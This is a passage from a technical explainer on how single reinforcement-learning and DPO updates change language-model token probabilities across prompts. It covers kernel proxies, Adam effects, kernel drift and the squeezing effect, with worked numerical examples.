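| Same | o has probability 0.1 in both; a different alternative has 0.9 in each | 0.81 |
| Same | o has probability 0.99 in both; the same alternative has 0.01 in both | 0.0002 |
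| Different | Both contexts give o and o′ a probability of 0.5 each | −0.50 |
| Different | o and o′ each have 0.1 in their own context; a third token has 0.9 in both | 0.81 |
| Different | No token is likely in both contexts | about 0 |

In the fourth case, both contexts involve a choice between the same two words, and rewarding one lowers the probability of the other. In the fifth, rewarding either token raises the probability of the other, because both gain probability from the same most likely token.

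Cheng and colleagues argue that pairs of different tokens usually matter little, because a token sampled in one context tends to have a tiny probability in the other. In the responses they sampled, the values of r · r′ that were clearly different from zero came mainly from pairs of the same token. Even among those pairs, most values were zero, as expected if the model is confident about most of what it writes. So the fifth case in the table is possible but seems uncommon.

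### An example with two prompts

A small example combines the two factors. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, each response is one token long, and the update changes only W. The features are h = (1, 0) at x and h′ = (0.8, 0.6) at x′, so h · h′ = 0.8. The predictions are π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at x and π′ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) at x′. At x, the model samples the first token, which has an advantage of 1. The learning rate is 0.1.

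The residual at x is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). The logits at x change by 0.1 times this vector, or (0.05, −0.03, −0.02). At x′ they change by 0.8 times as much, or (0.04, −0.024, −0.016). We then subtract the average change under the current predictions, which is 0.012 at x and −0.0088 at x′:

| Token | Probability at x | Change in log-probability at x | Probability at x′ | Change in log-probability at x′ |
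|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (sampled at x) | 0.5 | +0.0380 | 0.2 | +0.0488 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.0420 | 0.5 | −0.0152 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.0320 | 0.3 | −0.0072 |

The update raises the sampled token's log-probability more at x′ than at x, the prompt it was sampled from. The features at x′ are less aligned with the update, but the token was less likely at x′ and so has a larger residual there, (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). Its kernel with the updated token is the feature inner product times the residual inner product, 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.488, compared with 0.38 for the updated token with itself. The shortened same-token formula would give 0.32 and 0.25, both about a third too low. The gain in probability is still larger at x, from 0.5 to about 0.519, than at x′, from 0.2 to about 0.210.

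The effect of the update at x′ depends on the features there. With h′ = (0, 1), the log-probabilities at x′ don't change. With h′ = (−0.8, 0.6), every change at x′ reverses sign, and the token rewarded at x loses 0.0488 in log-probability at x′.

The predictions at x′ also matter. If they were (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), with the original features, the third token would gain 0.0044 at x′, even though the same update makes it less likely at x. This happens because the update lowers the second token's logit more than the third's, and the second token has nearly all the probability at this x′.

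### Removing tokens from an update

Cheng and colleagues tested the proxy's main prediction, that influence is concentrated in pairs of identical tokens that the model is unsure about. They compared a normal update with one that left a chosen set of tokens out of the loss, and measured the log-probability of another token after each. If that log-probability is higher after the normal update, the removed tokens were boosting the other token. The boost rate is the share of cases in which this happens.

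| Tokens removed | Boost rate, output matrix only | Boost rate, all parameters | Average boost, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.6% | 50.2% | 0.005 |
| Same token, low confidence | 74.1% | 75.0% | 0.031 |

Removing random tokens was about as likely to lower the observed token's probability as to raise it. Removing identical, low-confidence tokens lowered it in about three out of four cases, and relaxing either condition weakened the effect considerably. The boost rate also rose steadily with the proxy's predicted influence.

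This is good evidence because the experiment intervenes on the update instead of only correlating gradients with outcomes. However, Cheng and colleagues used plain gradient steps. They avoided the Adam optimizer because its first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient entry, which would hide differences in gradient size between tokens.

The proxy seems to capture which kinds of tokens influence one another on average, but it is less reliable for individual tokens. In another test on the same training setup, Cheng and colleagues compared a step on all parameters with a step on W alone, using the same batch of responses. The two steps moved a token's log-probability in the same direction about 70% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 50% if rises and falls were equally common. Later sections cover this coupling's effects within a batch, including token flipping, where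 a token's log-probability moves against the sign of its own advantage.

### What the proxy leaves out

Tomihari writes the missing part down exactly. The empirical neural tangent kernel is the sum of two components:

Θ = (h · h′) I + W J′ₕ Jₕᵀ Wᵀ

The matrices Jₕ and J′ₕ hold the derivatives of the features with respect to all parameters below the output layer. Tomihari calls the first term the representation component and the second the gradient component. Placing the first term between the two residuals gives the output-layer proxy. The second term describes how an update changes the features, and it covers nearly all of the network's parameters.

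The representation component treats every token of the vocabulary separately. Changing the logit of "therefore" at c changes only the logit of "therefore" at c′. The gradient component first multiplies the residual r by Wᵀ. The resulting vector, Wᵀr, is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the features, and a token affects the updates to the lower layers only through this vector.

Computing the lower layers' inner products exactly takes a backward pass for each piece of text being compared. *GRACE* (2026), a method for selecting training data, avoids this by dropping the Jacobians and comparing only the vectors Wᵀr. Their inner product is rᵀ WWᵀ r′, where WWᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows of W. If the rows for "therefore" and "thus" are similar, the two words can now influence each other. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*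 (2026), which traces a model's outputs to training examples, gives this as the reason its method can match a text with a paraphrase. But the Jacobians determine whether two contexts rely on the same parameters, so two tokens can have identical vectors Wᵀr and still barely affect each other through the lower layers.

*Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* averages Wᵀr over all tokens of a response and argues that the gradient of every earlier layer is a linear function of this average. The linear relation holds for each token separately, but each token has its own Jacobian, so the vectors of two tokens can cancel in the average while their parameter gradients do not. The averaged feature is therefore best treated as a rough summary.

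The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 30 competition problems and computed the cosine similarity of the averaged features between responses. After ordinary GRPO training, the mean was 0.208 and 5.9% of pairs had a negative cosine. After training with a reward that favoured distinct gradient directions, the mean was 0.064 and 28.1% of pairs were negative. Similarity in meaning, measured with a separate text-embedding model, was slightly higher after the second kind of training, at 0.769 compared with 0.738. Two solutions with similar meanings may therefore still move the parameters in different directions.

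### Similar features and rising confidence

How alike are the features of unrelated prompts? Tomihari computed feature vectors for 500 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied user requests:

| Model | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.606 | 0.085 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.656 | 0.324 | 0.042 |

These are high values. If two contexts have features of equal length and a cosine of 0.6, an update to W computed at the first context moves the logits at the second by 60% as much as at the first, whatever the two prompts are about.

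Tomihari uses this to suggest why responses become less varied during reinforcement learning. Suppose that h · h′ is never negative. The sampled token always has the largest entry of r, and that entry stays largest after every entry is multiplied by the same non-negative number and reduced by the same average. Through the representation component, a rewarded token therefore gains at least as much log-probability as any other token in every context. Since the model tends to sample tokens to which it already gives high probability, Tomihari concludes that rewarding them makes its predictions more confident.

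The premise holds for all the prompts in the table, since even their smallest cosines are positive. But Tomihari measured the features only at the end of the prompt, and nearly all tokens in a reinforcement learning update come later. Cheng and colleagues found that the features of tokens inside responses generally had positive inner products, especially for pairs of the same token. This is evidence that the premise usually holds, but Tomihari's proof needs it to hold for every pair of contexts.

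The step from the premise to rising confidence is weaker. If every sampled token earned the same positive advantage, the first-order effects would average out to zero, so for confidence to rise, the rewards must favour tokens that are already likely. A token that is likely in one context may also be unlikely in another, as in the example with two prompts, where the premise holds. We can measure confidence by the entropy, −Σ π(v) log π(v), which is lower when the probability is more concentrated. Both predictions start with an entropy of 1.030. The update lowers it to 1.017 at x but raises it to 1.037 at x′, where the rewarded token had been the least likely of the three, so the model becomes less confident at x′.

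Confidence did rise in Tomihari's experiments. During GRPO training of Pythia-2.8B, the entropy of the response's first token fell in every epoch. When the training data was split by reward, the average entropy after one epoch was 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. Both results fit the argument, but they also fit a simpler account in which training concentrates probability on well-rewarded responses and feature similarity plays little part.

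In another of Tomihari's experiments, only the output matrix was trained for one epoch, so the features stayed fixed and the representation component was the whole kernel. The reward barely improved. When training then continued on all parameters, the reward rose quickly, and by more than in a run that trained all parameters from the start. In that model at least, most of the improvement in reward depended on changes to the layers that the output-layer proxy ignores.

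## When the first-order formula is accurate

The influence formula, Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ ηA K, assumes a small step, plain gradient ascent and a single update. Real training runs usually break the last two assumptions, because they use the Adam optimizer and take hundreds or thousands of steps.

### The size of the step

The example with two prompts used a learning rate of 0.1. With η = 1, the changes at x′ are:

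| Token | Predicted change in log-probability | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| First (rewarded at x) | +0.488 | +0.454 |
| Second | −0.152 | −0.186 |
| Third | −0.072 | −0.106 |

Every prediction is too high by 0.034, which is 7% of the predicted change for the first token and almost half for the third. At η = 0.1 the error is 0.0003, about a hundredth as large.

The error is the same for all three tokens because it comes entirely from the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which they share. The update changes only the output matrix W, and the logits are linear in W, so the formula gets their changes exactly right. But the log-denominator is a convex function of the logits, so the formula never underestimates a log-probability when only W changes. To second order, the error is half the variance of the logit changes under the model's predictions at x′, which is 0.030 here. Higher-order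 terms make up the rest. Because the errors have the same sign, they add up over a long response, from 0.0003 per token to 0.3 over 1,000 tokens, while first-order effects on different tokens can cancel.

A large enough step can reverse the sign of the change in log-probability. When the predictions at x′ are (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), a small step slightly raises the third token's log-probability. At η = 4, the formula predicts a rise of 0.176, but the log-probability falls by 0.160.

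In a full network, the update also changes the features. If a step changes the weights of two consecutive layers, the logits depend in part on the product of the two changes, which a first-order formula leaves out.

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, work out how small a step has to be in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and the reward is 1 or 0. They follow the log-odds of success on a prompt, log(p/(1 − p)). A parameter move of length s changes the log-odds by sΔμ to first order, where Δμ is the inner product of the move's direction with the average score of correct responses minus that of wrong ones. Dividing the earlier formula for expected reward by p(1 − p) gives the same expression, which holds whichever prompt the move came from.

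Suk and Duan prove that the error is at most (L + 8G²)s², where G is an upper bound on the length of any response's score and L is an upper bound on how fast a score changes as the parameters move. If s is below Δμ / (2(L + 8G²)), the error is at most half the predicted gain, so accuracy must rise. They also construct a problem in which Δμ is positive at every step but the steps are too long, starting at about 60Δμ / (L + G²), so accuracy falls at every step and approaches zero.

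When Suk and Duan account for individual tokens, the safe step length becomes roughly proportional to Δμ(1 − p)/T, where T is the typical response length. GRPO divides by response length, which supplies the factor 1/T. But its step length is also proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks more slowly than 1 − p as the model approaches perfect accuracy. GRPO's step is therefore about ten times as long relative to the safe length at p = 0.99 as it is at p = 0.5. Suk and Duan suggest that this is why accuracy sometimes stalls below 100%.

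Suk and Duan's theory shows how the threshold scales but doesn't give a learning rate, because G and L are unknown for a large model. In three GRPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with the accumulated value of sΔμ roughly as predicted. This supports the log-odds formula more than it supports the threshold. Suk and Duan also point out that Δμ varies between prompts, so a step that is safe for one prompt may overshoot on another.

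### Adam

Most optimizers rescale the gradient before taking the step. If P is the matrix that does this, the step is Δθ = ηA P g, and the influence formula becomes

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ ηA g′ᵀ P g

Plain gradient ascent is the case where P is the identity matrix. If P is fixed, symmetric and positive definite, the new kernel is symmetric, like K.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square, and moves the parameter by ηm/√v. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) On the first step, after Adam corrects for starting both averages at zero, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by η regardless of the gradient's size, in a direction set by the gradient's sign.

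Suppose g = (3, 0.1), g′ = (0.5, −1) and the advantage is positive. The plain kernel is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, so a plain gradient step raises the observed log-probability. Adam's first step raises both parameters by the same amount, even though the second has little effect on the updated response. The observed response depends strongly on the second parameter, so the kernel becomes g′ · sign(g) = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the observed log-probability falls.

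The kernel is also no longer symmetric, because P now depends on the updated pair. If we update on the second pair and observe the first, the kernel is g · sign(g′) = 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. For a single sample, the first step also doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, so advantages of 0.1 and 10 produce the same first step.

Later in training, v mostly reflects earlier gradients, so P is nearly independent of the current sample. If past gradients were typically about 3 in both entries, P divides each entry by 3, and the kernel in the example becomes positive again, at 0.47. So the sign of an influence can depend on the optimizer's history as well as the two responses. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for tracing model behaviour to training data, uses the stored values of m and v to convert each example's gradient into an Adam update direction.

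Some evidence from supervised training suggests that the correction matters in practice. *OptiSelect* (2026) reviews LESS, a 2024 method that chooses fine-tuning examples by comparing their Adam update directions with gradients from a target task. For models trained with Adam, this consistently worked better than comparing plain gradients. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) treats the plain inner product as justified only for plain gradient steps, and modifies the calculation to split an Adam update into separate contributions.

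Adam also weakens Tomihari's argument that the remainder is negligible because the learning rate and the gradient norm are small, since that argument assumes plain gradient ascent. With η = 10⁻⁶ and a gradient of length 1, a plain step has length 10⁻⁶. Adam's first step on 1.5 billion parameters can have a length of 10⁻⁶ × √(1.5 billion), or about 0.04, which is nearly 40,000 times as long. The remainder might still be negligible for a step of that length, but we can't infer this from the gradient norm.

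### Momentum, clipping and weight decay

The average m also gives Adam momentum. With the usual setting, each step uses 10% of the current gradient and 90% of the previous average. The observed log-probability can therefore change even if the current batch has no gradient, because earlier batches are still moving the parameters. The current batch's influence is also spread over the current and later steps, with weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The first ten steps account for about 65% of the total weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies this carry-over and Adam's nonlinear scaling as the two obstacles to tracing influence through an Adam run.

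We can isolate the effect of one batch by comparing two steps from the same parameters and optimizer state, one with the batch's gradient and one with that gradient set to zero. This also removes the effect of weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Whatever the batch, weight decay adds about −ηλ g′ · θ to the observed log-probability, where λ is the decay strength.

Gradient clipping shortens the batch gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. Under plain gradient ascent, this scales all first-order influences by the same factor without changing their signs. The factor depends on the whole batch, so one sample with a very large gradient can reduce the influence of all the others. Shorter steps also make the remainder smaller. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, used aggressive gradient clipping to keep reinforcement learning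 stable after finding that a KL penalty slowed learning.

PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO takes its cap on repeated updates, instead clips each token's importance ratio (its current probability divided by its probability at sampling). If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) writes each token's weight as its advantage times its ratio, times 0 if the token is clipped and 1 otherwise. We can replace A with this weight in the influence formula. A clipped token's own gradient is zero, but gradients from other tokens can still change its probability.

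### Natural gradient and LoRA

The natural policy gradient uses the inverse Fisher matrix, P = F⁻¹, which shrinks the update along directions that would change many log-probabilities at once. With F = diag(100, 1), the two scores from the Adam example have a kernel of 0.015 − 0.1 = −0.085. The plain kernel was positive because of the first parameter, whose contribution the natural gradient divides by 100.

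The number of entries in F is the square of the number of parameters, so F is too large to store for a large model. *ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025) describes PPO and GRPO as rough substitutes for the natural gradient that take several clipped steps. The ISOPO method approximates the natural gradient in a single step. Its simpler version estimates how much each response's gradient would change the policy and rescales the gradient accordingly, one layer at a time.

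The second version directly uses the matrix M of kernels between the responses in a small batch, computed separately for each layer. It replaces the list of advantages a with (M + cI)⁻¹a, where c is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If c is zero and M is invertible, a layer's first-order effect on the batch's log-probabilities is proportional to M M⁻¹a = a, so the effect on each response depends only on its own advantage and not on those of the other responses. This is not guaranteed for responses outside the batch.

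Abrahamsen tested ISOPO on grade-school maths problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. After 50 steps, the version that rescaled each response by its effect on the policy had a higher validation score and a lower KL divergence from the original model than REINFORCE or GRPO. The experiment had only a few runs per method. It also applied a variant of Adam to the ISOPO gradient, so the actual preconditioner combined the two.

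LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, changes the kernel because it changes which parameters are trained. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀, adds a product BC of two much thinner matrices, and trains only B and C. The kernel is then the inner product of the gradients with respect to B and C. In the usual setup, B starts at zero and C at random values, so only B has a nonzero gradient on the first step. On that step, the LoRA kernel replaces the full kernel's inner product a · a′ of a layer's inputs in two contexts with (Ca) · (Ca′). The random matrix C roughly preserves inner products, up to scale, but the approximation is noisy when C has few rows.

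In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the LoRA gradient has about 0.5% as many entries as the full gradient, according to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Computing a kernel from LoRA gradients therefore takes far less computation, but the resulting kernel describes LoRA training. It predicts full training only to the extent that it agrees with the kernel computed from full gradients.

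### Kernel drift over many steps

Over many steps, the total change in the observed log-probability is approximately the sum of the single-step effects, each computed with the kernel at that step. To predict the total from the starting model, we also have to know how the kernel changes during training, which is called kernel drift.

For a pair of tokens, K equals r′ᵀ Θ r, so it can drift for two reasons. The empirical neural tangent kernel Θ may change as the network's internal features change, and the residuals r and r′ change whenever the predictions do. In the example with two prompts, Θ is constant because the features are fixed, but one step with η = 1 still lowers K between the rewarded token at x and the same token at x′ from 0.488 to 0.265. Most research on drift concerns Θ, but K can drift even when Θ is stable.

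When Θ hardly changes, researchers say that training is in the lazy regime. The network then behaves almost like its linearization, a model whose logits are the original logits plus the original gradients times the change in parameters. The evidence for this in supervised training is mixed:

- *Mining Useful General Data* reports that during LoRA fine-tuning of two 8-billion-parameter models on a financial task, the kernel matrix kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the initial matrix. Its size could change.
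- Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove bounds on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linearization. They assume a squared loss and add a penalty for moving away from the original parameters. They note that in earlier experiments, fine-tuning without such a penalty was not always close to linear.
- Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, trained small networks from scratch to fit a sine curve. Predictions that kept the initial gradients became steadily worse, while predictions that recomputed them along the way stayed nearly exact for 20,000 epochs.

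*Mining Useful General Data* proves that when the kernel's direction stays nearly constant, training follows the initial kernel up to an error term. Even at a cosine of 0.99, this term can be as large as 14% of the kernel's norm times the norm of the loss gradient. The kernel's large entries dominate the cosine, so a weak influence between two unrelated prompts could change sign without changing the cosine much. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also show that a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its linearization, but too strong a penalty makes fine-tuning less effective.

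In a more direct test for reinforcement learning, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) linearized published models, each around its starting model, and measured the KL divergence between each trained model and its linearization.

| Starting model | Training | KL from trained model to linearization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised, mixed data | 12.73 |
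| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, maths | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, code | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, maths and code | 17.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO, maths | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | DAPO (a variant of GRPO), maths | 0.052 |

The linearization worked well for every model trained with reinforcement learning and failed completely for both supervised models. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, kernels between 256 samples changed much less during reinforcement learning than during supervised fine-tuning.

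The contrast may be due more to how far the parameters moved than to the training method. Any model whose parameters have barely moved is close to its linearization, and the supervised runs may have changed their models much more. Within reinforcement learning, the approximation also began to fail when the researchers extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps. The test used the actual final parameters, so it shows that the logits were nearly linear in the parameter change, but not that anyone could have predicted that change from the initial gradients.

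In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of linearity. They found that most weights and token log-probabilities changed nearly linearly during training, with R² above 0.7. This held in 13 settings, including runs with plain gradient steps instead of Adam and with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶. For supervised fine-tuning from the same base model, the typical R² for the weights was only about 0.4.

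If both the kernel and the average training signal were stable, we would expect the log-probability to rise steadily, but other combinations of kernel and signal behavior could produce the same trend. The paper attributes the trend to rewards being so noisy that only frequent patterns remain after averaging. Its supporting theorem assumes the lazy regime, so the theorem isn't evidence that training is in that regime. *TraPO* (2025), which derives the effect of a GRPO update on responses to another question, similarly assumes that the kernel is roughly constant, citing theory about very wide networks.

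The evidence on reinforcement learning thus concerns whole runs and averages over many tokens. The closest test of single steps is the experiment in which Cheng and colleagues removed tokens from an update, and it used plain gradient steps.

### Taking the step and measuring the change

The most direct way to find out whether the formula works for a particular model is to take the step:

1. Save the parameters and the optimizer's state.
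2. Compute log π(y′ | x′) for every observed pair.
3. Take the training step on (x, y) and compute the same log-probabilities again.
4. Restore the saved state and compare the measured changes with the predicted ones.

The responses and the software that computes their log-probabilities must stay the same throughout. Numerical precision also matters, because bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in training, stores only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so a weight change of 10⁻⁶ is usually lost in rounding, while 32-bit numbers preserve it.

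Repeating the check with the opposite advantage separates the first-order effect from most of the error. The second-order term is the same for both steps, so it cancels when we subtract one change from the other. In the two-prompt example at η = 1, halving the differences gives 0.4845, −0.1555 and −0.0755. The remaining error is 0.0035, about a tenth of the original.

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, ran this kind of check on Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it separately on single sentences, such as statements about invented entities, and measured how the loss changed on all the others. The influences were generally asymmetric, so training on one sentence could affect a second much more than training on the second affected the first. In a small image classifier, the influences were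 roughly symmetric.

The plain formula predicts symmetry for both, even though Matelsky and colleagues divide each loss by the number of tokens. Overly large steps or an optimizer like Adam could explain the asymmetry. Either way, a plain inner product of gradients would have poorly predicted how fine-tuning changed Phi-3. The experiment used supervised training, but the same check works for a reinforcement learning step.

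### Predicting the change with a Jacobian-vector product

To check the first-order formula against the measured change, we also need the change it predicts, g′ · Δθ. One way to get this is to compute g′ by backpropagation and take its dot product with the step Δθ. For 1,000 observed pairs, this takes 1,000 backward passes, each producing a vector with billions of entries.

A Jacobian-vector product gives the same number without computing g′. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all parameters, and its product with Δθ is the rate at which each output changes as the parameters move along Δθ. *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning* (2024) explains the two ways to compute such derivatives automatically. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, gives the derivatives of one output with respect to many inputs. Forward mode gives the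 derivatives of many outputs with respect to one input, which here is the distance moved along Δθ.

In forward mode, the computer carries two numbers for every intermediate quantity, its value and its rate of change along Δθ. In the example with two prompts at η = 1, the logits at x′ have rates of (0.4, −0.24, −0.16). The softmax step subtracts their probability-weighted average, −0.088, which gives the predicted changes in the log-probabilities, (0.488, −0.152, −0.072). For a whole response, we add up the rates of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each observed pair takes one forward pass, with somewhat more compute than an ordinary one, and the only large vector to store is Δθ.

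Since Δθ can be any step, the method also handles Adam, momentum, clipping and weight decay without a formula for P. Comparing its prediction with ηA K helps to locate the source of an error. If the Jacobian-vector product for the actual step matches the measured change but ηA K does not, the step was small enough for the first-order approximation, and the error comes from leaving out the optimizer's effect on the step. If the Jacobian-vector product is wrong too, either the step was too large or rounding error distorted the measurement.

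When the step is too large for the first-order formula, we can average Jacobian-vector products at several points between the old and new parameters, as Honarvar does for larger models. In the two-prompt example, the rate for the first token is 0.488 at the start of the step and 0.417 at the end. Their average, 0.452, is much closer to the exact change of 0.454 than the original prediction was.

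## How penalising one response can lower the probability of a good one

When the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability of any response whose kernel with the penalised one is positive. This is a problem if the penalised response is wrong and the other is a correct answer to the same prompt. Researchers first studied the effect in training on pairs of good and bad responses, and later looked for it in GRPO.

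### Where the probability goes

If the logits for a single context are free parameters, a step on token o changes them by ηA(e_o − π). When A is negative, the logit of o falls by η|A|(1 − π(o)). The logit of every other token v rises by η|A|π(v), so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest increase.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01), and we penalise the last one with η|A| = 1. The logits change by (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, −0.99), and the new probabilities are about (0.803, 0.139, 0.056, 0.002). The second and third tokens lose probability even though their logits rose. The first token gains 0.103, and only 0.008 of that comes from the penalised token.

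With free logits, the kernel of two tokens is the inner product of their residuals, so for any token v other than o the influence formula gives

Δ log π(v) ≈ η|A| (π(v) + π(o) − Σᵤ π(u)²)

To first order, v gains only if its probability is above Σᵤ π(u)² − π(o), which is 0.528 in the example. The threshold is lower when the penalised token is more probable, so the outcome depends heavily on which token we penalise:

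| Penalised token | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| First | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Second | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| Third | 0.829 | 0.144 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

Penalising the first token raises the probability of all the others and increases the entropy from 0.83 to 0.96, whereas penalising the fourth reduces the entropy to 0.63. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* describes the case in which a few tokens share most of the probability and the update penalises one of them. Most of the lost probability then goes to the other likely tokens, which the paper presents as a benefit because those tokens may begin other valid solutions to the problem.

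### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call the flow of probability towards the most likely token the squeezing effect. For a model with fixed features and a trainable output matrix, they prove that the penalised token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains it, whatever the step size. They also argue that the remaining tokens tend to lose more when the distribution is peaked and the penalised token is already unlikely. In a simulation with 50 classes, they penalised a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵. The most likely class gained a lot of probability, and every other class lost some, including several that had been fairly likely.

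They proposed the effect as an explanation for a puzzle in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. If the two responses have scores g₊ and g₋, a DPO step is

Δθ = ηc (g₊ − g₋)

DPO rewards the chosen response and penalises the rejected one with the same positive weight, c, which shrinks as the model favours the chosen response more strongly than a fixed reference model does. But in practice, the chosen response often becomes less likely too.

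Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. Nearly all of these probabilities eventually fell. They fell more slowly for rephrasings of the chosen response than for rephrasings of the rejected one, as we would expect if training on a response also affects similar responses.

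To find where the missing probability went, the researchers added up the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the chosen response. Over eight epochs, this total rose from −113 to −63. Because the most likely token can change between measurements, the rise shows that the predictions became more peaked, but not that any particular response gained probability. Responses also lost probability faster when the model had gone through more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which fits the theory because fine-tuning makes the predictions more peaked.

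Squeezing cannot happen at the token where the chosen and rejected responses first differ. Both responses have the same context there, so the model's predictions π cancel: (e₊ − π) − (e₋ − π) = e₊ − e₋. If the logits are free parameters, the update changes only the logits of those two tokens. Squeezing requires the contexts to differ, as they do after that token. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction of reward and penalty at these later tokens to future work.

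If penalising unlikely responses is harmful, making the rejected responses likelier before DPO should help. An experiment tested this by including them in the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. Two other language models compared the results of the modified and standard training. Before DPO, the modified version did slightly worse, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to one judge and 60% according to the other.

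*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to growing residuals. Rewarding a token shrinks its residual, but penalising it makes the residual grow, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. The paper proposes dampening this growth with an optimizer that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher.

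### When the better response falls

The formula for several samples in one step gives a more general condition. Suppose a step rewards a correct response with weight a and penalises an incorrect one with weight b. To first order, the correct response changes by

Δ log π(y₊) ≈ η (a ‖g₊‖² − b g₊ · g₋)

The correct response becomes less likely if g₊ · g₋ > (a/b) ‖g₊‖², where g₊ and g₋ are the score vectors of the correct and incorrect responses, and a and b are their weights in the update. In DPO the weights are equal, so the kernel between the two responses, g₊ · g₋, has to exceed the correct response's kernel with itself, ‖g₊‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is possible only if the incorrect response has the longer score vector.

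For example, let ‖g₊‖² = 4, ‖g₋‖² = 9 and g₊ · g₋ = 5, with ηc = 0.01. The log-probability of the correct response changes by 0.01 × (4 − 5) = −0.01 and that of the incorrect one by 0.01 × (5 − 9) = −0.04. Both fall, but the gap between them widens by 0.03, which is enough to lower the DPO loss. If we swap the two norms, both log-probabilities rise. The gap is an advantage-weighted sum of the two log-probabilities, so to first order the update can never shrink it.

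Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived these conditions for DPO and many of its variants in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). They used the term "gradient entanglement" because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. Variants with an extra term that rewards the chosen response raised that response's log-probability, as expected from the general condition when a/b is larger.

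In a smaller experiment, they trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected one gave the wrong label, with the surrounding text varied. When the whole response was "Positive" or "Negative", the kernel soon became negative and the chosen response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the kernel was positive and the chosen response became less likely. Its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

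The output-layer proxy shows how words shared by both responses can lower the chosen response's probability. Suppose "judgement" has probability 0.9 after the chosen label and 0.6 after the rejected one, with the same single alternative in both contexts, and the features are identical and of length 1. The word's kernel with itself in the chosen response is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Its kernel with the same word in the rejected response is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08. The second kernel is larger here because the word has a lower probability after the rejected label, and so a larger residual. The penalty therefore outweighs the reward, and the log-probability of "judgement" after the chosen label changes by −0.06ηc.

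### Likelihood displacement and similar responses

Shared words are not the only cause. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that a preferred response can lose probability even when both responses are one token long and the model trains on a single prompt. They call this likelihood displacement. Their prompts contained statements that the model had to agree or disagree with. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs:

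| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token |
|---|---|---|---|
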